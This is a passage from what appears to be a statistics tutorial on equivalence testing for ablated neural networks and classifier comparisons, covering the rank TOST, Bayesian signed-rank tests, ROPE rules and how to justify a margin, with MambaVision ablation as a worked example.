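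The rank TOST can fail completely on right-or-wrong scores. Suppose an ablated network gives the same result as the original on 900 of 1,000 questions and gets the other 100 wrong where the original was right, so its accuracy falls by 10 points. Adding a 2-point margin (0.02) to each score difference turns the 900 zeros into small positive values, and the sum of their ranks far exceeds that of the 100 losses. The test then gives a significant result for equivalence within 2 points. Viespoli and Nanni avoid this problem because they apply the test to accuracies on whole data sets.

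### Prompts, data sets or seeds

The signed-rank test assumes that the paired differences are independent, and what counts as one difference depends on the claim. To claim that a circuit matches the model on a certain kind of prompt, a researcher needs independent prompts of that kind. For a claim about tasks in general, each task or data set provides one difference. For a claim about a training or pruning method, each difference comes from a separate run with a different random seed.

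Ablation tends to affect prompts from the same template similarly. If each template supplies k prompts and the differences within a template have a correlation of r, the variance of the mean is 1 + (k − 1)r times what it would be with independent prompts. With 15 templates, 20 prompts each and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 4.8, so the 300 prompts estimate the mean about as precisely as 63 independent prompts would. A simple fix is to average the differences within each template and run the test on the 15 averages.

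*Tracing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Dynamic Attention Localization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used an even smaller unit. It had a model describe 500 images and compared the model's attention patterns on hallucinated words, which named things not in the image, with those on real ones. It reports signed-rank tests with p < 0.001 and describes the measurements as independent, but words in the same description are related. A hallucinated word also has no natural partner among the real ones, so it is not clear what the pairs were. Averaging each kind of word within an image would have given one proper pair for every image that had both.

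Larger units of analysis are safer, but there are fewer of them. With n differences, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2ⁿ. For five differences that is 0.0625, so a signed-rank test at the 0.05 level needs at least six. Three random seeds, a common number in machine learning, are too few to give a significant result.

Viespoli and Nanni ran into this limit when they compared their choice of layers with removing the same number of parts at random. They used ten configurations on at most five data sets each, so no single configuration could reach significance. They also pooled the results into 46 pairs, found that their method did better in 37, and report p < 10⁻⁶. But the 46 pairs come from the same five data sets, and several share the same unpruned network, so they are far from independent. Averaging the gains within each data set leaves five numbers, all positive, which give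 p = 0.063. Their method is probably better than random removal on these networks, but five data sets can't establish that for images in general.

The same concern applies, in a milder form, to the 12 data sets in the main analysis. Five contain images of plankton and two contain images of the larynx, so the 12 are not independent samples of image classification tasks. Each also counts as one observation, whatever its size. The cancer data set has only 60 test images, so a single image changes the accuracy by 1.7 points, which is nearly the entire margin. Viespoli and Nanni trained each head with one fixed seed, so the differences in accuracy include an unknown amount of random variation from training.

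The choice of unit also determines how small a difference can be significant. In a separate comparison, Viespoli and Nanni tested their method against TOAST, which replaces blocks with a simple linear map. They used McNemar's test, with each of 50,000 ImageNet images as a unit. With four blocks removed from DINOv2, accuracy was 86.46% with their method and 86.19% with one version of TOAST, and this 0.27-point difference was significant at p < 0.001. In the main analysis, which used data sets as units, an estimated loss of 13 points had narrowly missed significance.

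Like an ordinary sign test, the signed-rank test can reject because of a trivial difference when the sample is large. If differences between logits had the same spread as in the running example, about 1,800 independent prompts would give it an 80% chance of detecting an average change of 0.01 logits, which changes the odds of the right name by 1%. Eftekharizadeh found an edit in Qwen3-8B whose effect was only about 0.01% as large as that of changing the cue, yet the effect's 95% interval excluded zero.

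### The paired t test, permutation and the bootstrap

Three alternatives use the actual sizes of the differences. One is the paired t test, which does not require the differences to be symmetric in large samples. It does assume that their mean is roughly normally distributed, which is doubtful when a few prompts account for most of the change.

A permutation test for paired data flips the signs of the actual differences instead of their ranks. With ten differences, it computes the mean under all 1,024 sign patterns and counts the means at least as far from zero as the observed one. In the running example, 222 are, so p = 0.217. The test is exact if the differences are symmetric around zero under the null hypothesis, which the signed-rank test also assumes, but it gives large failures their full weight. For an equivalence test, the researcher shifts the data by the margin before flipping the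 signs.

The bootstrap repeatedly draws new samples of the same size from the observed differences, with replacement, and computes the mean of each. The middle 90% of these means form an interval to compare with the margin. The bootstrap does not assume symmetry, and it works equally well for other quantities, such as the share of prompts that lose more than 1 logit. But with ten prompts, this simple bootstrap interval is about 15% narrower than the t interval, which makes it too easy to declare a match.

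The table shows the results of all four methods on the ten differences and on the example with five failures in 100 prompts, assuming that the small changes in that example cancel exactly.

| Method | Ten paired differences | Five failures in 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Signed-rank test | p = 0.275 | p ≈ 0.40 |
| Paired t test | p = 0.21 | p = 0.025 |
| Permutation test of the mean | p = 0.217 | p ≈ 0.03 |
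| Bootstrap 90% interval for the mean | about −0.14 to 0.01 | −0.54 to −0.12 |

On the first data set, the choice of method makes little difference. On the second, the three methods that use the mean detect the damage, but the signed-rank test does not. It therefore seems best to base the main test on the mean and report the Hodges–Lehmann estimate beside it. If the two disagree, as they did for DINOv2, the individual differences will usually show why.

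All these methods can use units larger than a single prompt. For example, a permutation test can flip the signs of all the differences from one template together, and a bootstrap can resample whole templates. None of these methods can detect a failure that is missing from the sample. If an ablation ruins 1% of prompts, a random sample of 100 will contain no ruined prompts 37% of the time.

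## Classifier comparisons: the Bayesian signed-rank test

At a margin of 0.10 logits, both versions of TOST were inconclusive on the ten paired differences, with p-values of 0.22 and 0.246. The Bayesian signed-rank test gives the probabilities of a practical loss, a match and a practical gain, which p-values do not provide. Like TOST, it needs a margin m. Bayesians call the interval from −m to m the region of practical equivalence (ROPE).

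Benavoli, Mangili and colleagues (2014) devised the test in *A Bayesian Wilcoxon signed-rank test based on the Dirichlet process* to compare classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. They ran two classifiers on many data sets and treated the difference in accuracy on each data set as one paired difference. They tested only which classifier was better. The tutorial *Time for a change*, by some of the same researchers, added the ROPE. *Bayesian Rank-Based Hypothesis Testing* describes a different test with almost the same name, which computes a Bayes factor, so researchers who report a "Bayesian signed-rank test" should state which one they used.

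### Random weights

Ten prompts cannot settle how common each size of difference is. A loss of 0.31 logits occurred on one prompt in ten, but it might occur on 2% of all such prompts, or on 30%. The test simulates many possibilities:

1. Draw a random weight for each paired difference, so that the weights sum to 1. They come from a Dirichlet distribution, which in the simplest version makes every possible set of weights equally likely.
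2. Average the two differences in every pair of prompts, including each prompt paired with itself. Weight each average by the product of its two prompts' weights.
3. Add up the weights of the averages below the ROPE, inside it and above it.
4. Record which of the three shares is largest, then draw new weights and repeat.

If wᵢ is the weight of difference dᵢ, the share inside the ROPE in one draw is

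inside = Σ wᵢ · wⱼ, over all ordered pairs with −m ≤ (dᵢ + dⱼ)/2 ≤ m

and the other two shares have the same form. The posterior probability of a match is the proportion of draws in which the inside share is the largest. *Time for a change* uses 150,000 draws, which take less than a second, and declares a result when one of the three probabilities exceeds 0.95.

A researcher can set that threshold by weighing a wrong verdict against no verdict. Suppose a wrong verdict has a loss of 20 and no verdict has a loss of 1. Declaring a match then has an expected loss of 20 × (1 − P), where P is the probability of a match, and this is below 1 only if P is above 0.95. A researcher who thinks a wrong verdict is 100 times as bad as no verdict should require 0.99.

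### One hundred pairs

Ten differences form 100 ordered pairs, of which 90 combine two different prompts and 10 combine a prompt with itself. Averaged over all draws, the product of two different weights is 1/110. The average square of a single weight is 2/110, twice as much, because a weight that happens to be large is multiplied by itself. Each self-pair therefore counts double, and the total is 90 + 2 × 10 = 110. At the narrower margin, the count is:

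| Average of the pair | Two different prompts | Same prompt twice | Weighted count | Mean share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below −0.10 | 32 | 4 | 40 | 0.364 |
| From −0.10 to 0.10 | 54 | 5 | 64 | 0.582 |
| Above 0.10 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 0.055 |

At the margin of 0.25, only two averages lie outside the ROPE: −0.31 paired with itself, and −0.31 paired with −0.22. The first counts twice and the second counts once in each order, so the weighted count is 4. The mean shares are 0.036 below, 0.964 inside and 0 above.

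Benavoli and colleagues prove that this kind of average reproduces Wilcoxon's statistic. With no margin, the mean share of positive averages here is 32/110, or 0.291, which equals the positive rank total of 16 divided by 55.

The posterior probability of a match is the proportion of draws in which the inside share is the largest, so a mean inside share of 0.582 does not mean that a match has a probability of 58%. Finding the posterior probability normally takes a simulation, but at the margin of 0.25 a bound is enough. The lower region could have the largest share only if the two largest losses together received more than 71% of the weight, which happens in fewer than 4 draws in 10,000. The probability of a match is therefore above 0.999.

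At the margin of 0.10, the inside share exceeds the lower share by 0.218 on average, but the difference has a standard deviation of roughly 0.3 across draws. The lower share must therefore be the largest fairly often, so the probability of a match is below 0.95 and the result is undecided. Finding the exact probability would require a simulation.

### What "largest" means

A match in this test means that the average difference on two randomly chosen prompts falls inside the ROPE more often than below or above it. This describes typical prompts, and the mean difference can still lie outside the ROPE. The two are easy to confuse. *Recent Trends in the Use of Statistical Tests* (2020), a guide to comparing optimisation algorithms, describes the shares in the simpler sign-test version as probabilities about the mean difference. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms*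 (Wainer, 2022) also treats the quantity in the signed-rank version as a mean.

Suppose disabling a component changes nothing on 80% of prompts and causes a loss of 6 logits on the other 20%. The average loss is 1.2 logits, but two random prompts are both unaffected 64% of the time. With enough prompts, the test will therefore declare a match with a probability close to 1, even at a margin of 0.10. This happens whenever fewer than about 29% of prompts are affected, since 0.71 squared is about one half. The rank TOST has the same limit in large samples. *Time for a change* points out that the Bayesian version does not require symmetric differences, but that doesn't make it sensitive to the mean.

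Right-or-wrong scores give misleading results with this test, as they do with the rank TOST. In the earlier example of 100 losses in 1,000 questions, about 81% of pairs of questions have an average score difference of zero, so the result is again a match within 2 percentage points.

The test can also miss a real match. If the differences follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the inside share is the largest only when the margin is more than about 0.30 standard deviations of the paired differences. With the running example's standard deviation, that is about 0.045 logits. If the margin is narrower, the test will not find a match however many prompts the researcher runs. TOST would eventually find one, because the standard error of the mean shrinks as the sample grows, while the spread of individual differences does not.

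A researcher who cares about the mean can keep the random weights and change the third step to compute the weighted mean of the ten differences in each draw. The researcher then counts how often that mean lies inside the ROPE. This method is the Bayesian bootstrap, which Benavoli and colleagues identify as the source of their simplest prior.

### A prior that starts from a match

The calculations so far used only the observed differences. The full test adds a pseudo-observation, an invented difference that represents the prior. The researcher chooses its value, z₀, and its strength, s. *Time for a change* uses z₀ = 0 and s = 0.5, so the pseudo-observation counts half as much as the difference from a real prompt.

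A prior with all its weight on zero gives a match a probability of 1 before any data arrive, because zero lies inside the ROPE. Suppose a researcher then runs a single prompt and its difference is also inside the ROPE. Every pair still has an average inside the ROPE, so the probability remains 1, even though one prompt is too little evidence to accept a circuit.

Moving the pseudo-observation shows how much of this certainty comes from the prior. If it is an enormous loss instead of zero, the probability of a match is only 0.54 with one prompt inside the ROPE. The probability rises to 0.93 with five such prompts and passes the 0.95 threshold with six, at 0.954.

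In the running example, the effect is smaller but still visible. At the margin of 0.10, the mean shares are:

| Pseudo-observation | Below | Inside | Above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.364 | 0.582 | 0.055 |
| Zero | 0.348 | 0.602 | 0.050 |
| Enormous loss | 0.420 | 0.530 | 0.050 |
| Enormous gain | 0.331 | 0.530 | 0.139 |

Leaving out the pseudo-observation does not solve the problem. Benavoli and colleagues, citing the statistician Donald Rubin, note that the test then gives zero probability to any set of values that contains no observations. A single prompt inside the ROPE would again produce certainty.

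They recommend using all possible priors of a given strength at once. For their one-sided test, it is enough to run the two extreme priors, which place the pseudo-observation far below and far above the data. If the two results disagree, the test returns "indeterminate"; otherwise it returns the shared result. They suggest a strength of (√17 − 3)/2, about 0.56, at which the first real observation halves the range of answers that the different priors allow.

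In their simulations with 30 data sets, about 16% of runs were indeterminate at one true difference they examined. When a false positive was weighted 19 times as heavily as a miss, the ordinary Wilcoxon test was right in about half of these runs, which they compare to guessing at random. This is a weaker criticism than it seems, because any test is close to a coin toss when the data lie near its threshold, and the median p-value in these runs was close to 0.05. But the check takes little effort, and it would be sensible to require a probability above 0.95 under both extremes before declaring that an ablated network matches the original.

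The prior matters less with more data. *Time for a change* repeated ten comparisons on 54 data sets with the pseudo-observation at each extreme and found only minor changes. In one comparison, however, the probability that one classifier was practically better than the other fell from 0.955 to 0.944, which crossed the threshold.

Software defaults can also affect the verdict. The R function *bSignedRankTest* places the pseudo-observation at zero, sets the ROPE to ±0.01 and makes 1,000 draws by default. A ROPE of ±0.01 is one percentage point when the differences are in accuracy, but for logit differences it would be a tenth of the narrower margin used here. With 1,000 draws, the estimate of a true probability of 0.95 has a simulation error of about 0.007, which is enough to change a close verdict, while 150,000 draws reduce the error to below 0.001.

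### Five classifiers on 54 data sets

The tutorial's comparisons show how the Bayesian verdicts differ from those of a difference test. Three of its five classifiers are naive Bayes (NB), a simple probabilistic method, and two refinements of it, AODE and HNB. The other two are a decision tree, J48, and a close variant, J48gr. Each paired difference is the gap in average accuracy on one data set, and the ROPE is ±1 percentage point. Half of the ten comparisons are enough to show the pattern:

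| Comparison | Wilcoxon p-value | First practically better | Match | Second practically better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NB and AODE | 0.000001 | 0.000 | 0.103 | 0.897 |
| J48 and J48gr | below 0.001 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| AODE and HNB | 0.654 | 0.001 | 0.956 | 0.042 |
| NB and J48 | 0.463 | 0.228 | 0.004 | 0.768 |
| HNB and J48 | 0.067 | 0.966 | 0.015 | 0.019 |

The two decision trees differ consistently, but the difference is small enough to count as a match. AODE and HNB also match, which could not be concluded from their p-value of 0.654. NB and J48 have a similar p-value, but the probability that they match is only 0.004. This is probably because the difference in their accuracy varied widely between data sets, so few average differences fell within one point of zero.

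The difference between HNB and J48 is not significant in an ordinary two-sided test (p = 0.067), but HNB is *practically better* by the 0.95 rule, which sounds like a stronger claim. The probability of 0.966 is almost exactly 1 − 0.067/2, which corresponds to a one-sided test with no margin. When the ROPE is narrow compared with the spread of the differences, it seldom has the largest share, and the test mostly compares losses with gains. "Practically better" then means that large gains are more common than large losses, but it does not establish that the typical gain exceeds one point.

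Wainer argues that the tutorial does not justify its ROPE of one percentage point and that nobody has proposed an agreed ROPE for other common measures. Logit differences have no agreed ROPE either, so a researcher has to justify a margin from scratch. Wainer also warns against using the test for many comparisons at once. According to the tutorial, however, a ROPE reduces false alarms.

### A different model in the simulations

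The tutorial recommends a Bayesian hierarchical model over the signed-rank test. (Wainer mistakenly reports the reverse.) The signed-rank test treats the average on each data set as exact. The hierarchical model also uses the separate results behind each average, so it can account for how noisy each average is. It assumes that the true differences on the data sets come from a common distribution, and pulls noisy estimates towards the overall mean.

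The Bayesian signed-rank test and the hierarchical model can disagree. In a comparison of AODE and J48, the signed-rank test gave a probability of 0.911 that AODE was practically better. The hierarchical model gave a probability of 0.46 that AODE was practically better and 0.51 that the two classifiers matched.

Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, tested this model on simulated classifiers. In one experiment, the true differences on individual data sets were spread around half a percentage point, well inside a ROPE of ±1 point. They ran 500 simulations for each number of data sets. With 50 data sets, the ordinary Wilcoxon test rejected the hypothesis of no difference in about 25% of runs, and this rate rose as they added data sets. Using the hierarchical model, they found a match in about 40% of runs and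 never found a practical difference. When they centred the distribution on exactly zero, they found a match in about 70%.

Corani and colleagues did not include the Bayesian signed-rank test in that experiment, so these results do not show how it would have performed. The methods they compared also answer different questions. The Wilcoxon test's rejections were correct, since the true difference was not zero. The hierarchical model identified a trivial difference better because it had a margin and the Wilcoxon test did not.

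The rank TOST would have been a fairer comparison. Corani and colleagues consider running the signed-rank test twice, against differences of +0.01 and −0.01, but dismiss the idea because failing to reject both hypotheses would not prove a match. That is correct, but TOST declares a match when it rejects both. Their conclusion that hypothesis tests cannot detect equivalent classifiers therefore holds only for difference tests.

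The model is conservative, so it detected a difference less often than the Wilcoxon test when the true difference lay just outside the ROPE. The two had similar power once the true difference was above 2 points.

### ROPE rules and TOST

A ROPE works with any posterior distribution. One common rule uses the 95% highest-density interval (HDI), the shortest interval that contains 95% of the posterior probability. If the whole HDI lies inside the ROPE, the researcher accepts a match. If it lies entirely outside, the researcher declares a difference. If it lies only partly inside, the researcher makes no decision.

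The posterior for the mean of the ten paired differences can be computed without simulation. *Time for a change* shows that under a standard flat prior, which favours no particular average difference, this posterior has the same t distribution as the ordinary t test. Here it is centred on −0.063, with a 95% HDI from −0.168 to 0.042. The probability that the mean lies inside the ROPE is 1 minus the sum of the two one-sided p-values from TOST.

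| Method | Margin 0.10 | Margin 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| TOST on the mean | p = 0.22, undecided | p = 0.0015, match |
| 95% HDI for the mean | undecided | match |
| Probability that the mean is in the ROPE | 0.77, undecided | 0.998, match |
| Bayesian signed-rank test, no pseudo-observation | below 0.95, undecided | above 0.999, match |

The methods agree here but differ in strictness. TOST requires the larger of the two p-values to be below 0.05, the 0.95 probability rule requires their sum to be below 0.05, and the HDI rule requires each to be below 0.025. If the margin had been 0.15, the networks would have matched under TOST (p = 0.047) and the probability rule (0.952), but the HDI rule would have been inconclusive. With this prior, a 90% HDI would give the same results as TOST.

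The probability is also more informative than a verdict of "undecided". *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE) Procedure* (2019) criticizes the HDI rule for giving the same answer whether the interval barely crosses the edge of the ROPE or is spread evenly over both sides of it. Probabilities of 0.94 and 0.50 call for different next steps, since a few more prompts might be enough to reach a decision in the first case.

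The tutorial applied a t test of this kind, adjusted for overlapping training data, to all ten pairs of classifiers on each of the 54 data sets separately. The test found no significant difference in 341 of the 540 comparisons. In 74 of these, the posterior probability of a match was above 0.95, and the other 267 remained undecided. Forty of the 74 matches were between the two nearly identical decision trees. Of the 199 significant differences, the Bayesian analysis confirmed 142 as practical differences, reclassified 6 as matches and left 51 undecided. The posterior was numerically the same as the distribution behind the t test, so these extra distinctions came from the ROPE, and TOST would also have found all 80 matches.

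### Error rates after calibration

Bayesian and frequentist methods differ more when researchers use the thresholds customary for each. *Decisions about equivalence* (2023), by Maximilian Linde and colleagues, compared TOST, the HDI rule and the interval Bayes factor, which measures how much the data raise the odds that the difference lies inside the margin. Linde and colleagues recommended the interval Bayes factor because it detected equivalence more often in small samples.

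Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, responded to an early version of Linde et al.'s paper by repeating its simulations with each Bayesian threshold adjusted so that the methods had the same maximum rate of false matches. With 25,000 simulated data sets for each of 1,836 scenarios, the Bayes factor, the HDI rule and an optimal frequentist test then found true matches almost equally often. The optimal frequentist test is more powerful than TOST in small samples. Changing the width of the prior made no visible difference after this calibration.

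To allow 5% false matches, the HDI rule needed intervals containing between 34% and 94% of the posterior, depending on the scenario. The Bayes factor needed thresholds between 4.0 and 196.2, whereas researchers commonly use 3 or 10. At those common thresholds, Linde and colleagues had found false-match rates above 60% with a narrow margin of 0.1. By contrast, the standard 95% HDI has a false-match rate well below 5%.

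The prior partly explains the 60%. The simulations used a broad prior that puts about 9% of its probability inside a margin of 0.1, so the odds of a match start at roughly 1 to 10. A Bayes factor of 10 multiplies those odds by ten, so a reader who sees "strong evidence for equivalence" may not realise that the odds of a match are still only about even.

In *Practical Implications of Equating Equivalence Tests*, Linde and colleagues reply that calibrated results have little bearing on how people use these methods. They have a point, since few researchers calibrate their thresholds. But the lack of calibration is also a reason not to adopt the Bayes factor at its usual thresholds just because it finds more matches. When certifying a circuit, a false match is usually a more serious error than a missed one.

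Benavoli and colleagues' simulations fit Campbell and Gustafson's argument. They assigned a loss of 1 to a miss and a larger loss to a false positive, and adjusted the Bayesian test's threshold to these losses while keeping the Wilcoxon test at the 0.05 level. When the loss for a false positive was 4, the average loss was 0.044 for the Bayesian test and 0.050 for the Wilcoxon test. When it was 19, which makes the two thresholds comparable, both tests averaged 0.061. The Bayesian test's advantage at smaller losses came largely from adjusting its threshold, and a frequentist can also choose a different significance level.

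### From data sets to prompts

The original paper and the tutorial apply the test to classifiers. *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations* (2023) illustrates the test by comparing two time series classification methods on 108 data sets. Using the test to compare an ablated network with the original, with prompts in place of data sets, is a proposal.

The same arithmetic works for comparing an ablated network with the original. As with the ordinary signed-rank test, a researcher should first average the differences within each template, or the posterior will be too narrow. A hierarchical model that treats templates as data sets and prompts as repeated measurements would use more of the data. The tutorial's version includes a correlation for overlapping training sets, and a researcher would have to remove or replace that correlation. This version also took about three minutes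 per comparison on 54 data sets, so it suits a final check on one circuit better than a search through thousands.

For a claim about average behaviour, the posterior for the mean is again the better main result, and the signed-rank probabilities can be reported beside it to describe typical prompts.

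## Blocks removed from MambaVision: choosing and defending a margin

Every method so far gives a match for the ten paired differences at a margin of 0.25 logits and an inconclusive result at 0.10. The data give no reason to prefer either margin, so a researcher has to defend the choice on other grounds. Kousar and Zia (2026) give reasons for their margin in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, in enough detail to check.

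MambaVision is an image classifier whose later stages mix attention blocks, which compare image patches with one another, and Mamba blocks, which read the patches in sequence and update a running state. The T, S and B sizes have 12, 12 and 15 of these blocks. Kousar and Zia ablated one block at a time, replacing its output with its average over 256 reference images, and measured accuracy on the 50,000-image ImageNet validation set.

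### A perturbation of the same size

Mean ablation removes what a block computed, but it also pushes the residual stream some distance at a particular point in the network. Accuracy could fall because of the push alone. If x is the block's output and x̄ its average, the ablation adds

Δ = x̄ − x

to the residual stream. As a matched control, Kousar and Zia added the same numbers with their channels shuffled, so that (3, 0, −1) might become (0, −1, 3). The shuffled perturbation has the same length and enters at the same place, but its direction no longer has anything to do with what the block computed. They repeated this with ten shuffles per block and averaged the results.

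The content effect of a block, in percentage points, is

C = accuracy with the shuffled perturbation − accuracy with the real ablation

C is positive when the real ablation does more harm than the shuffled perturbation. In the T model, ablating block L2B4 caused a drop of 1.13 points and the shuffled perturbation caused a drop of 1.29, so C was −0.16.

The content effect, averaged over the 12 blocks of T, was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to 0.016. This interval lies inside the margin of 0.10, so the real and shuffled perturbations did equivalent damage by the interval form of TOST. A second control, which flipped the signs of randomly chosen channels instead of moving them, gave an interval from −0.036 to 0.030.

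To check that their comparison didn't always produce a match, Kousar and Zia ran the same code on two classifiers without Mamba blocks. In these models, a block's content did matter. The real ablation of one layer in DeiT-Small lowered accuracy by 4.2 points more than its shuffled control did, and the largest such gap in Swin-T was 1.0 point. They also found that one shuffle per block isn't enough. The content effect of Swin-T's first block appeared to be 1.65 points with one shuffle, but only 0.32 with ten.

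*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* objects to random controls that match only the size of a perturbation, because a random direction usually does less damage than a meaningful one of the same length, which makes the meaningful one look special. The study therefore aims to calibrate its random perturbations to disrupt the model as much as the meaningful ones do. Kousar and Zia could not do this, because damage is the outcome they wanted to compare. Shuffling can instead do too much damage. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, it caused a drop of 10.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the real ablation, possibly because it moved large values into channels that are normally small.

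### A match with the control, not with the original

This result does not show that the ablated networks match the intact one. All 12 ablations lowered T's accuracy, by 0.34 points on average, and for L2B4 McNemar's test gives p < 10⁻³⁸. At a margin of 0.10 points, none of the 12 would pass an equivalence test. Eleven lost more than 0.10 points, and L2B1 lost 0.084, so at least 42 of the 50,000 images went from right to wrong. Even if no other image changed between right and wrong, the 90% interval for L2B1's loss would extend past 0.10 points.

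The match shows that damage from a single ablation is poor evidence about what a MambaVision block computes. L2B4 would be the most important block in T if blocks were ranked by damage, but a perturbation with none of its content does at least as much harm. The network seems fragile at some positions whatever the perturbation contains. With perturbations of about the same relative size, it loses 0.58 points at L2B5 and 0.08 at L2B1.

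The match also applies only to the average over blocks. Five of the 12 estimated content effects exceed 0.10 points in magnitude, some positive and some negative. Judging by the published intervals, only about two blocks would pass on their own. In DeiT-Small, effects between −8.7 and 4.2 points average −0.108, barely outside the margin, so the pooled test came close to passing a network in which the direction of the perturbation plainly matters. Anyone who pools blocks should also publish the result for each block, as Kousar and Zia did.

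The results changed with the score and the image size. Almost every block of T differed detectably from its shuffled control when measured by the log-probability of the right class. When Kousar and Zia enlarged the images from 224 to 384 pixels and recomputed the averages, the pooled content effect was 0.23 points, outside the margin.

### The grounds for 0.10 points

Kousar and Zia fixed the margin after a pilot with one shuffle per block and before the runs with ten. They give two reasons for the margin.

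One reason is the spread between shuffles. For a single block of T, the damage had a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.08 points across the ten shuffles, and the most and least harmful shuffles typically differed by 0.17. They argue that a content effect below 0.10 is smaller than the typical difference between two equally valid shuffles. This overstates the typical difference, because 0.17 is the gap between the extremes of ten shuffles. With the median standard deviation of 0.05, two randomly chosen shuffles differ by only about 0.06 on average. The test also concerns an average over 12 blocks, which varies much less than one block does. Even with a single shuffle per block, the pooled effect ranged from −0.049 to 0.014.

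Comparing the margin with the typical damage is better, because researchers care about that effect. The margin is 30% of the average damage in T, where L2B1 was the only block whose removal did less than 0.10 points of damage. But Kousar and Zia used the same margin for the other two sizes, where this argument is weaker. The margin is nearly half the average damage in S and over 90% of it in B, where seven of the 15 blocks did less damage than the margin when removed.

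The pilot would also have given them a rough idea of the effect's size, so they did not choose the margin entirely blind. None of this matters much for T or S, because their intervals would fit inside a margin of 0.05. The interval for B runs from 0.016 to 0.058, so the conclusion depends on the margin.

### Blocks that do little damage

A fixed margin is easy to meet when removing a block has little effect. If removing a block lowers the score by 0.1 points, the loss of its content can't account for much more than that, so the block is likely to pass whether or not its content matters. The average ablation lowered the score by between 0.11 and 0.34 points in the three MambaVision models, but by 1.66 in Swin-T and 2.10 in DeiT-Small.

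Kousar and Zia therefore added a measure that scales content effects by damage, the content share:

R = √[ Σ max(C² − v, 0) / Σ d² ]

The sums run over blocks, d is the accuracy lost to the real ablation, and v is the sampling variance of C, which they subtract because noise inflates C². R is 0 when the shuffled perturbations reproduce the damage of every block, and 1 when the content effects are as large as the damage. Because the effects are squared, positive and negative ones cannot cancel. They counted a network as equivalent on this measure if the 95% upper bound of R was below 0.5. They set that limit later, in response to reviewers, and say it should be read as descriptive.

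| Network | Average damage | Pooled content effect, 90% interval | Within ±0.10 | R | Upper bound of R below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | −0.044 to 0.016 | yes | 0.20 | yes |
| MambaVision-S | 0.21 | −0.038 to 0.019 | yes | 0.42 | no |
| MambaVision-B | 0.11 | 0.016 to 0.058 | yes | 0.25 | yes |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | 0.02 to 0.12 | no | 0.24 | yes |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | about −0.15 to −0.06 | no | 0.91 | no |

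MambaVision-S passes with the fixed margin and fails with the scaled one, while Swin-T does the reverse. MambaVision-B passes with both, but noise alone would give it an uncorrected share of 0.32, so its R of 0.25 is weak evidence. Only MambaVision-T has a convincing match on both measures. Kousar and Zia therefore conclude that removing MambaVision's blocks does little damage. They do not conclude that the blocks lack the content effects found in other networks.

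R is also sensitive to single blocks, because squaring gives the largest values most of the weight. Most of DeiT-Small's 0.91 comes from its first layer, where shuffling did far more harm than the real ablation. Without that layer, the published figures give an R of about 0.46. Swin-T's first block lowers R instead, because ablating it does a lot of damage but its content effect is small. Excluding that block raises R from 0.24 to about 0.43. These two blocks therefore account for most of the gap between the two controls.

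### Other ways to set a margin

**Variation between training runs.** A difference smaller than the usual gap between two training runs of the same network is hard to call important. Kousar and Zia could not use this gap to set a margin, because only one trained copy of each MambaVision size is public. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) used it in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*. They studied a method that makes a classifier forget a class of images by updating only certain weights, and compared the method's choice of weights with a random choice of the same size. Scores varied by about 3 to 4 points between random seeds, so they set the margin at 5 points in advance. The two choices matched on a measure of how much information about the class survived. On one of their two data sets, both scored about 52 points above a network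 retrained without the class, so the 5-point margin was also small compared with a difference that clearly matters.

However, seed variation measures noise, which can be large even where small differences matter. In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) examined 25 copies of the language model BERT, each trained from a different seed. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.2 points on one language task, 0.5 on another and 6.1 on a third. A margin of one standard deviation would be about 30 times as wide on the third task as on the first, so the test would be most lenient on the task with the noisiest results.

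The same objection applies to margins based on measurement precision. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) compared a linear method with a small neural network for reading a signal from a model's activations. With a margin of 0.03 in correlation, twice a measurement tolerance, the two methods matched across ten models. After Carmichael tuned the small network's settings, it beat the linear method by more than 0.03 in six of the seven models where the signal was strong enough to count as preserved.

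If researchers already know of a change that matters, the margin should be smaller than its effect. Ternovtsii and Bilak included a control that ought to fail, a router with five times as many routing parameters. They also reported results at a margin of 0.05, and the control would have passed at that margin because its 90% interval, −0.041 to −0.025, fits inside it.

The wider margin in the running example, 0.25 logits, has a similar problem. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by 5%, or about 0.18 logits. With enough prompts, the ablated network would pass as a match at that margin, even though these heads copy the answer into the output. A margin of 0.10 is easier to defend for this task.

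The margin can also be the smallest effect that a rival explanation predicts. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which studies when language models should hand a problem to an external tool, used a margin of 5 points because an explanation based on the model's preferences required a difference of at least 5. According to the paper, equivalence within 5 points is still compatible with an effect at that threshold. Strictly, a passing TOST rejects a difference of exactly 5 points, but a difference of 4.5 remains possible.

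Knopov and Shvai based their margin on the practical consequences of a difference, not on whether it could be detected. They compared two methods of training an image model, one of which was harder to implement and tune. They scored each model by its AUROC, here the probability that it ranks a random unfamiliar image as more unusual than a random familiar one. They set the margin at 0.01 because a smaller improvement would not have justified the extra work, and a larger loss would have ruled out the new method. They acknowledge that they adopted this margin only when they analysed the data.

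This approach suits a pruned network that people will use, because someone can say how many extra errors are acceptable. Kousar and Zia's 0.10 points, for example, is one image in 1,000. The approach helps less with a circuit, because nobody is harmed when an explanation is off by 0.1 logits. For a circuit, a known component is usually a better reference for setting the margin.

A well-argued margin may still require too many training runs to test. Knopov and Shvai had two runs per method, and their 90% interval ran from −0.032 to 0.043. By their formula, 80% power would take 45 runs per method at a margin of 0.005, 12 at 0.01 and about five at 0.02, even if the methods were identical. Widening the margin to reduce the number of runs changes the claim being tested.

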